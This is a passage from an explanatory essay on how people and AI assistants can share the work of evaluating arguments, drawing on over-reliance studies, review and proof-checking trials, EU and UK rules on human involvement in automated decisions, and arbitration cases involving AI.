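| Find the conclusion and premises | Yes, for a short statement | Little | Yes, by rereading the statement | Reading the list is enough | Assistant, and the councillor compares the list with the statement |
| Supply unstated premises | Partly: it's hard to say which premise is fair | Some | Yes, if the assistant marks its additions | Yes | Assistant offers several, councillor chooses |
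| Identify the type of argument | Yes | Little | Yes, but the wrong questions follow until someone does | No | Assistant, and the councillor confirms |
| Ask the critical questions | No: a missing question is hard to notice | Some | Only if someone thinks of the missing question | Yes | Councillor first, then the assistant adds more |
| Check the evidence | Quotations yes, omissions no | Little | Before the vote, if someone notices | The main passages are enough | Assistant searches, councillor reads the main passages, a clerk reads the whole report |
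| Judge the support | Only the arithmetic | Yes | Before the vote | Yes | Councillor sets the standard of proof and judges, software calculates |
| Weigh counterarguments | No | Yes | Before the vote | Yes | Assistant suggests some, councillor weighs them |
| Give the verdict | No | Yes | A closure yes, a collapse no | Yes | Councillor |

Sometimes the answers conflict. The councillor can't check a load calculation, and an error in it could kill someone, but it involves little value judgement and the councillor can understand the verdict without redoing it. A second engineer should check it, since the councillor could only sign off on the figures. More generally, a step that is hard to check should go to a better-qualified checker, and the councillor has reason to do it in person only if it involves a value judgement or if they need to do it to understand the verdict.

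Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that a person or an AI agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise keep dividing the task until each piece can be verified with an available check. This works well for evidence, because "find out about the decay" divides into finding the figure, the date and the name of the inspector. It doesn't work for deciding whether the detour is worth it, because nobody could look up the answer to any of the pieces. Dividing a task can also leave out the main question, as happened when GPT-5-mini turned a case of deception into subtasks about gardening.

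The allocation doesn't have to be the same every time. To preserve people's skills, Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving them work that the machine would normally do. For example, the councillor could do every tenth case without the assistant, though nobody has tested whether that would be often enough. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest having experts write out their reasons, or list in advance how a decision might go wrong.

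### Who goes first

The councillor and the assistant can do the same steps in different orders. If the assistant goes first, it drafts an evaluation and the councillor edits it. *SmartBook* (2023) describes such a system, which drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts. The researchers tried it with ten analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards. Seventy per cent of participants strongly agreed that most analysts would learn to use it very quickly, and 80% strongly disagreed that it was hard to use. But a finished draft may be easy to use partly because it leaves the analyst little to think about, and it sets the report's subject before the analyst starts editing.

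If the councillor goes first, they reach a verdict alone and then see the assistant's. This prevents them from anchoring on the assistant's verdict, though people may anchor on their own first answer instead, as the participants who judged hotel reviews seem to have done. The councillor also needs enough time to do a complete evaluation without help.

In the remaining order, the councillor writes a draft with reasons, and the assistant comments on it without giving its own verdict. The councillor has set the question and has reasons that the comments can improve. However, the comments may leave out the same things as the draft. If the draft never mentions a temporary prop, an assistant that only improves existing points won't mention one either.

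### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Doctors had used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

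Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, most of whom worked with two designs. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

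| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people with forcing designs picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing seems to have made people a little more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

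Buçinca and colleagues found no clear differences among the three forcing designs. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than waiting in front of a blank screen for half a minute, which is much easier for a councillor with a long agenda.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but about equally difficult. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a council that lets its members vote for the design they like best may get a bad one. The forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people's answers with both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

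### Which question makes people think

A councillor may have to judge several pages of machine-written text, which involves more than the single decision of choosing an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work of this kind. In their main experiment, 214 people each reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a city council. For each task, the AI showed a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

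Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions assigned to their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

People asked to consider the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people asked to consider what might happen accepted it most often. The difference between these groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither group differed clearly from people who were asked no question. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of forcing question matters than that asking one helps.

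A further analysis seems to contradict even this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. The adjustment also reverses the order of all four groups, and people come out more accurate on the faulty tasks, although they were less accurate in the raw figures. These reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. That would strengthen the case for the assumptions question, but otherwise the main finding is in doubt.

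The questions took little extra effort, as overall workload was similar in all four groups. People found the assumptions question less demanding than both questions together. They rated the pair most helpful, although they did no better with it. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant was unsure how to start checking a draft. The assumptions question led that participant to notice that the plan relied on information missing from the source document.

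This is close to finding an unstated premise, so the question should also work for arguments. The councillor could pick a line in the assistant's evaluation and ask what assumptions about the engineer it rests on. It's better if the councillor answers without suggestions. In the experiment, participants could write their own answer or choose from a list, but GPT-4o had written both the plans and the assumptions on the list. An assumption the model missed in a plan might well be missing from the list too.

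### Comments on an analyst's draft

Intelligence analysts evaluate arguments as part of their job, often from conflicting reports. The *REASON* programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, aimed to help them with software that would work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The analyst writes a draft and presses a button, and the software suggests further evidence, including evidence against the draft's conclusion, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning.

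In an interview for DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, described a case in which the software finds a report that the analyst had overlooked and that contradicts the draft, and the analyst then lowers the confidence of the judgement. The analyst decides which of the software's comments to use, how much confidence to state and what the final report says. Rieber had spent years teaching analysts structured methods of reasoning. Analysts told him that the methods took too much time, so the programme aimed for something much quicker.

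Rieber also argued that software that writes whole reports would have to be almost perfect, because national security depends on them. Comments can be less reliable because the analyst can discard the bad ones. That is a good argument for this order, but it covers only the comments the software makes. An analyst who presses the button and gets no contrary evidence has nothing to discard and may conclude that none exists. In the footbridge example, a councillor whose draft comes back without a comment on the rival contractor might trust the engineer more than before.

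IARPA planned the programme in two phases, of 24 and 18 months, with proposals due in May 2023. Several teams would build systems, and an independent team would test whether these helped analysts find valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and write better reports. IARPA's description gives no results, so it shows that the programme was carefully designed but not that it worked. A council could usefully copy the planned test, since it would measure the quality of the finished report as well as whether analysts like the software.

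### Comments on 19,000 peer reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial of comments on human drafts in scientific peer review, where experts judge whether a paper supports its claims. The trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, took place at ICLR 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. The researchers randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, an AI system posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

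The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones, and they did not give it the reviewer's scores. Two copies of a language model suggested comments, and further copies merged them, removed the petty or mistaken ones and formatted the rest. The system posted comments only if they passed automatic tests. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received comments, and most of the others were good enough not to need any.

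Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The 26.6% excludes the selected reviews that needed no comments, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the comments clearly had an effect.

The updated reviews were 80 words longer on average. Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 of them in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments. Two AI researchers compared these with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. That figure applies to reviewers who accepted the advice. Most reviewers didn't accept it, and across all reviews they adopted about 18% of the comments.

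The verdicts hardly changed. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance, and average scores changed no more in one group than in the other. The reviewers had reached a judgement before the comments arrived, and they mostly kept it. This is a good result if the aim is to leave people in control, but the trial didn't measure whether their judgements became more accurate.

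One published example is less reassuring. A reviewer complained that a paper had looked at too few visual tasks. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other tasks and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in its wording for both questions unchanged. The system was not supposed to contribute ideas, but the paper's authors had to answer two machine-written questions that carried the reviewer's authority.

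AI comments still leave more to the reviewer than a machine-written review would. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) warns of inflated ratings, particularly when models draft whole reviews. AI comments can also come before review. For its 2026 edition, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors AI comments on their drafts before the deadline, partly to catch technical mistakes.

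### A step that people can delegate completely

Mathematics has one step that people can hand over entirely, which is checking whether a proof is valid. A proof checker such as Lean requires the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then tests whether every line follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any line fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore give mathematical proofs as an example of work that people can delegate without trusting whoever does it.

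The answers to all four questions favour delegation here. Checking takes little effort once someone has written the formal proof, validity involves no value judgement, the checker catches an error before anyone relies on the result, and nobody has to check the lines by hand to know that the theorem holds.

The checker can't verify that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind could get a valid proof of the wrong claim. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

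The work is divided similarly in the footbridge case, since software can work out the grounded extension without error but can't tell whether an argument is missing. But the calculation is a much smaller part of the councillor's work. Rieber makes the same point about intelligence reports, which have no formal rules for evidence and logic like those for grammar. No program can verify, as Lean verifies a proof, that decay in two beams makes a footbridge unsafe.

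### Do the authors understand their proof?

Nobody may understand a proof, even if it is valid and proves the right theorem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

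The committee responded by requiring a video with every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. The video can't add a missing proof or correct an error, so the paper must be complete and correct without it. Papers without a video count as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

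This separates understanding from validity and requires both. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody asks questions in a recorded talk, so an author could rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote. A short live conversation would be harder to fake, but 1,665 of them would be hard to arrange. Even the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch at 25 minutes each, and reviewers don't have to watch them.

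STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission. Reviewers may use language models if the authors consent, but they remain responsible for their reviews and decisions. The committee calls the new policies experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027.

A council could apply the idea by having the councillor spend five minutes before the vote explaining the case for closure to colleagues, without the assistant, and taking questions.

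### Overriding a step and reopening earlier ones

An evaluator in the lead can change any step, not just reject the verdict. Suppose the assistant recommends keeping the footbridge open because a rival contractor pays the engineer. A councillor who knows that the payments have ended would do better to correct the evidence and let the software recalculate everything that depends on it than to just vote for closure. Otherwise the mistake would stay in the file, and the assistant might use it again the next time the engineer gives evidence.

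The software has to keep track of which results depend on which. If the clerk adds the date of the last payment, the engineer's argument stands again, and the assistant should mark its old summary and recommendation as out of date. The inspection report and the list of premises haven't changed, so nobody needs to redo those steps. Without these links, the councillor has to start again or guess what the correction affects, and most people wouldn't do either two minutes before a vote.

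Tomašev and colleagues discuss the related problem of AI agents that run into difficulty partway through a task. If the failure is easy to reverse, the system can reassign the work automatically. If the task is critical and its effects are irreversible, the system should stop or call a human. An assistant could therefore repeat a failed search on its own, but it should interrupt the councillor if a new finding suggests that the beams might not hold, even if the evaluation is otherwise finished.

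Overriding also has to be about as easy as accepting, so the assistant should ask for a sentence of reasons in both cases.

### Records of who did what

The minutes record only the vote, so a council that wants to know who controlled the verdict needs a record of the steps. It could look like this:

| Step | Who did it | Result | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor's first verdict | Councillor, before seeing any advice | Keep the footbridge open | – |
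| Unstated premise | Assistant | "A council must close any unsafe bridge" | Councillor changed "must" to "should consider" |
| Evidence | Assistant | Three quotations on decay and one on the contractor's payments | Clerk added the date of the last payment |
| Standard of proof | Councillor | Clear and convincing evidence | – |
| Final verdict | Councillor | Close the footbridge until a survey | – |

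The first verdict is the most useful entry because the council needs it to measure how well its members rely on the assistant. The council doesn't get this verdict if the assistant goes first.

Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, because a user can't be expected to inspect the work of an agent that another agent delegated to. For long chains, they also propose that some agents either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew their authority. STOC instead expects authors to disclose how they used AI, suggests a paragraph on "AI methodology" in every paper, and will include a section in each review on how the reviewer used AI.

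Disclosure depends on honesty, and even a complete log records only what people did, not what they were thinking. The entry "councillor approved the premises" looks the same whether approval took ten minutes or one second. Recording the time would help a little, until councillors learned to leave the window open without considering the premises.

### When requests come too often

A councillor who has to approve every step may stop checking carefully. Suppose the assistant collects 200 quotations and asks the councillor to approve each one. At 30 seconds each, this takes an hour and forty minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully at the end. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many requests may start approving them out of habit. They call this alarm fatigue, after the way people stop reacting to constant alarms that are often false.

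As a remedy, they propose that the system proceed without interrupting the user when the uncertainty or the stakes are low, and require a justification or manual work when uncertainty rises or something unexpected happens. For the footbridge, the assistant might require a decision only on the unstated premise, the standard of proof and any conflict between the engineer and the council's inspector.

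This works only if the system's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The model in the study by Xu and colleagues assigned fairly high confidence to most of the mistakes that people could have corrected, so it would not have referred them to a person. The council could add random checks that don't depend on the assistant's confidence. If 10 of the 200 quotations are misleading, a clerk who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. That takes ten minutes at the same speed, and if the clerk finds one, that is a good reason to check the rest. Random checks can't find omissions, so someone still has to read the report.

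## Courts, arbitration and data protection law

A council can record who did each step, but a court or regulator deciding whether a human made a judgement may have little evidence beyond a signature. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act and arbitration law handle this problem differently.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

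The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a machine produce a score and an employee sign the decision. A dispute about SCHUFA, the German credit agency, tested this. SCHUFA uses a person's characteristics to calculate how likely they are to do something, such as repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

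The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to court, and the German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with the person. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low.

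The CJEU also reasoned that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank could not, since it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it. After the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, finds it less obvious that a score is a decision, and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judges therefore did not have to define "strongly". A lender who refuses 60% of applicants with low scores, after looking at their income and savings, might or might not meet that test.

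### What the ruling means for a delegated step

Article 22 covers decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to a verdict on whether a footbridge is unsafe. But suppose the café owner applies to the council for a hardship grant after the closure. A company's assistant rates the owner's argument for the grant from 0 to 100, and an official decides. If officials refuse almost every application rated below 40, the rating itself probably counts as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment, even though an official formally makes it. The company couldn't then avoid Article 22 by calling its rating preparatory.

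This test measures how closely outcomes follow the machine's output, so it can't distinguish careful agreement from rubber-stamping. Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility has the same limitation. To show which had happened, the council would need other evidence, such as notes the official made before seeing the rating.

It's also uncertain how far the reasoning extends to steps that don't produce a number. A summary that leaves out the owner's best point could decide the application just as a low rating could. But a summary has no cut-off, so the owner would find it much harder to prove that officials drew strongly on it. If the council ran the assistant itself, the court's concern about a gap between two organisations would not apply. The question would then be whether the official contributed enough to keep the council's decision from being "solely" automated.

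### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR rule applies only if no human really took part. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead lists uses that count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

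Article 14 also names *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since some raters in the study by Jain and colleagues followed many of the AI's mistakes despite warnings. Sterz and colleagues include causal power and epistemic access among their conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 covers these two better than it covers tiredness or lack of motivation.

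These duties don't yet apply to the uses on the Act's list. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 24 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems meant for public authorities. The original Act used that date for public-sector systems already on the market, so new systems for courts probably don't get the extra time.

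### Which court tasks are high-risk

The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. A council isn't a judicial authority, so this entry doesn't cover the footbridge, but its boundaries are a useful guide because judges evaluate arguments as part of their job. A system on the list can still fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or prepares for an assessment without influencing it much.

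The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to examples.

| What the system does for a judge | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword | No | It retrieves sources without interpreting them |
| Transcribes a hearing | No | It records without analysing |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No | It organises facts without drawing conclusions |
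| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No | The task is procedural and preparatory |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Yes | This takes a substantive assessment close to the final decision |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes | It interprets the law and influences the decision |
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | Yes | It interprets the facts and applies the law |
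| Improves the style of a finished judgment | No | The judge has already decided |
| Compares a finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it misses | No, if it doesn't suggest answers | It improves finished human work |

The system's list of factual questions is similar to the critical questions people ask about an argument. This exemption applies only if the judge drafted the decision before the system reviewed it. If the system gave the judge the same questions before the draft existed, there would be no finished work to improve, and the provider would need another ground for exemption.

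A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. It also can't do so by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the European Commission wants to assess the parts together if their joint output influences the decision. Its example is a system for repetitive cases that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new decision. Extracting the facts would be exempt on its own, but the combination is high-risk. The councillor who delegates seven steps separately and then decides from a summary of the results is in a similar position.

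The boundary is less convincing for timelines. If the footbridge dispute reached court and software built a timeline that omitted the date the contractor stopped paying the engineer, the judge might reject the engineer's evidence even though the software had evaluated nothing. The Commission recognises that selection can matter. It doesn't accept labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, and it warns that a transcription tool could become high-risk if it also summarised or selected the key arguments.

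These rules also cover arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute choose a private person to make a decision that is normally binding. A system that helps an arbitrator interpret facts and law for a binding decision is high-risk, while one that helps a mediator reach a voluntary agreement is not. For consumer disputes, the Commission notes separate EU rules from 2025 under which the parties must be told of any automated decision-making and can ask a human to review the outcome. Software used by the parties' own lawyers falls outside the judicial category, so an AI system may have chosen an argument's premises and evidence before it reaches the judge.

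### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A rating of the café owner's finances would be profiling. The more the official relied on it, the weaker the council's claim that a human was involved. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

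Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. In other cases an organisation can usually let a machine make a decision, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

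The law requires these safeguards only when a decision is solely automated, which gives organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. If the council can show that its official was meaningfully involved, the café owner loses the specific right to demand human intervention. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office on human review in public bodies, notes that many such decisions are still subject to review and transparency duties under other laws, and says the review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

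The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who accepts every recommendation unread would satisfy that test, because the officer could have rejected any of them. The ordinary test requires human involvement, so an unused veto shouldn't be enough to meet it.

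The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the ICO's position, the human reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the machine's output and be able to challenge or override it, and rubber-stamping doesn't count. A council can put authority in a job description and teach understanding in a training course, but it is harder to establish whether the official uses either. The ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

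According to the legal directory Chambers, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably make solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy, but the finding suggests that an organisation's belief that a human makes its decisions is weak evidence that one does.

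### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers arbitration, has built a service in which AI performs most steps of an evaluation and a human signs the result. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the system learned from human arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases, and experts then calibrated it.

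The association describes the process in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI separates the claims, analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues the final award.

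The parties never see the AI's draft. In the association's tests before the service launched, disputes finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026.

The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later in 2026. It also planned a Resolution Simulator for June. According to Mondaq, the simulator would use the same AI reasoning to produce simulated decisions in commercial and construction disputes. Parties could use a simulated decision to judge whether to settle. No human arbitrator would need to sign it, even if it led a party to drop a claim and so in effect decided the dispute.

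### Where the arbitrator could lose control

Having the parties check the summaries is a good safeguard. Each party knows its own case and has a strong motive to object if the AI leaves something out, which partly addresses the problem of missing arguments. But a party can check only whether the summary matches what it submitted, not whether the AI later gave a confirmed argument any weight or connected a reply to the objection it answers.

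The AI organises the case first, and the human arbitrator then reviews a finished draft. This order is the most likely to anchor the arbitrator to the draft.

| Step | How control could be lost | Facts that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The parties confirm summaries | They approve a fluent summary that omits a point | How often parties correct summaries, and how often omissions come to light later |
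| The AI analyses the claims | It overlooks a reply or sets the standard of proof without saying so | Its results on test files with known answers |
| The AI drafts the award | The arbitrator starts from its conclusion | Whether arbitrators who decide before seeing the draft reach different outcomes |
| The arbitrator reviews and signs | The arbitrator corrects wording and leaves the reasoning alone | How often outcomes change, how long review takes and how many planted errors arbitrators catch |

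The share of drafts that arbitrators change is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Changing the outcome in one draft out of fifty would be reassuring if the AI got one of the fifty outcomes wrong, but alarming if it got ten wrong. The association could test whether arbitrators catch serious errors by planting some in practice files. It should also count changes of outcome separately from changes of wording, since an arbitrator could rewrite every sentence and still keep the AI's outcome.

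Review time is most informative when it is very short. At two minutes a page, a 400-page file takes more than thirteen hours to read, so an arbitrator who signs after forty minutes can't have read it all, though they may have read the right parts. A long review is less informative, because the arbitrator could have spent the whole time on the draft without opening the evidence.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects businesses that try such services to track how long cases take, what they cost, how good the awards are and how often parties challenge them. None of these measures would reveal that an arbitrator had stopped thinking cases through, as long as the AI's drafts were good. The savings also put some pressure on arbitrators to spend less time on each case. Part of the 35% saving presumably comes from paying them for fewer hours, and the association expects the tool to let them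 handle more cases. That is fine if the AI only saves them typing, but they may also lose time they would have spent reading the evidence.

The association says that the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. An arbitrator without enough time to do so could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch. The parties' consent reduces the risk that the loser will claim the arbitrator exceeded their powers by using AI, although Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* warns that a losing party might still resist enforcement abroad. Parties who consent to a process in which a human reviews the draft have also not agreed to let the arbitrator sign it without review.

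### LaPaglia v. Valve

A party who suspects that an arbitrator handed the decision to AI may find it very hard to prove. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, in January 2025. He asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* calls it the first court case over whether AI-assisted drafting amounts to outsourcing an arbitrator's role.

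LaPaglia had three kinds of evidence. First, the award contained factual claims that nobody had presented to the arbitrator, including one that the children's game platform Roblox had done well with horror content. Second, he found the circumstances suspicious. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments, and had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. Third, a law clerk entered the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's response was that the paragraph's awkward and repetitive style suggested AI had written it.

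The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reprints LaPaglia's legal argument and Valve's reply. The parties' agreement provided for a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons, which LaPaglia took to mean that a human would decide and give the reasons. Courts had cancelled awards when an unqualified person sat on the panel, and he argued that they should do the same for a machine. He also quoted an old description of arbitrators who had other people examine the accounts in a dispute, then adopted their conclusions without looking at the receipts.

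Valve replied that LaPaglia's only evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. It added that his lawyer in the arbitration had recently been in trouble for filing a letter full of citations that AI had invented. The case LaPaglia quoted about the accounts also didn't contain the quotation, which seems to have come from an editor's notes printed with the case.

In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the amount in dispute didn't reach the $75,000 that federal courts require in cases of this type. She didn't rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

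The Roblox claim is the strongest part of LaPaglia's evidence, because it shows that material from outside the case got into the award. It doesn't show how, since an arbitrator can misremember something or find it on a bad website. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because people wrote awkward and repetitive prose long before language models existed. Even proof that AI wrote the paragraph would not establish who decided the case, since the arbitrator might have reached a verdict alone and asked for help with the background section. Saved drafts and chatbot exchanges could have settled this, and an arbitrator who keeps them can also answer a false accusation.

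### An award built on invented cases

A Quebec court decided the question that the Californian judge avoided. On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, it annulled an arbitral award in a dispute between an association of care homes and a health authority. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal citation in the award, and describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

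The principle behind the ruling is much older than AI. Sookman (2026) traces it to the maxim that whoever decides must hear the case, because a party has been heard only if the person who decides has listened. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that an award may stand if the arbitrator used AI minimally or for secondary tasks. The court rejected this award because the invented sources formed the core of its reasoning, not because the arbitrator had used AI at all.

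The invented cases made the ruling possible, but they are an imperfect sign that an arbitrator has delegated the decision. An arbitrator could listen to both sides, reach a verdict and then carelessly ask a chatbot for supporting cases, filling the award with fictitious citations even though a human had decided. Another arbitrator could paste the files into a chatbot and sign whatever came back. That arbitrator would have delegated far more, but if every citation were genuine, nobody reading the award would know. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. As models invent fewer sources, courts will lose the sign that exposed the arbitrator in this case.

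### Guidance for judges and arbitrators

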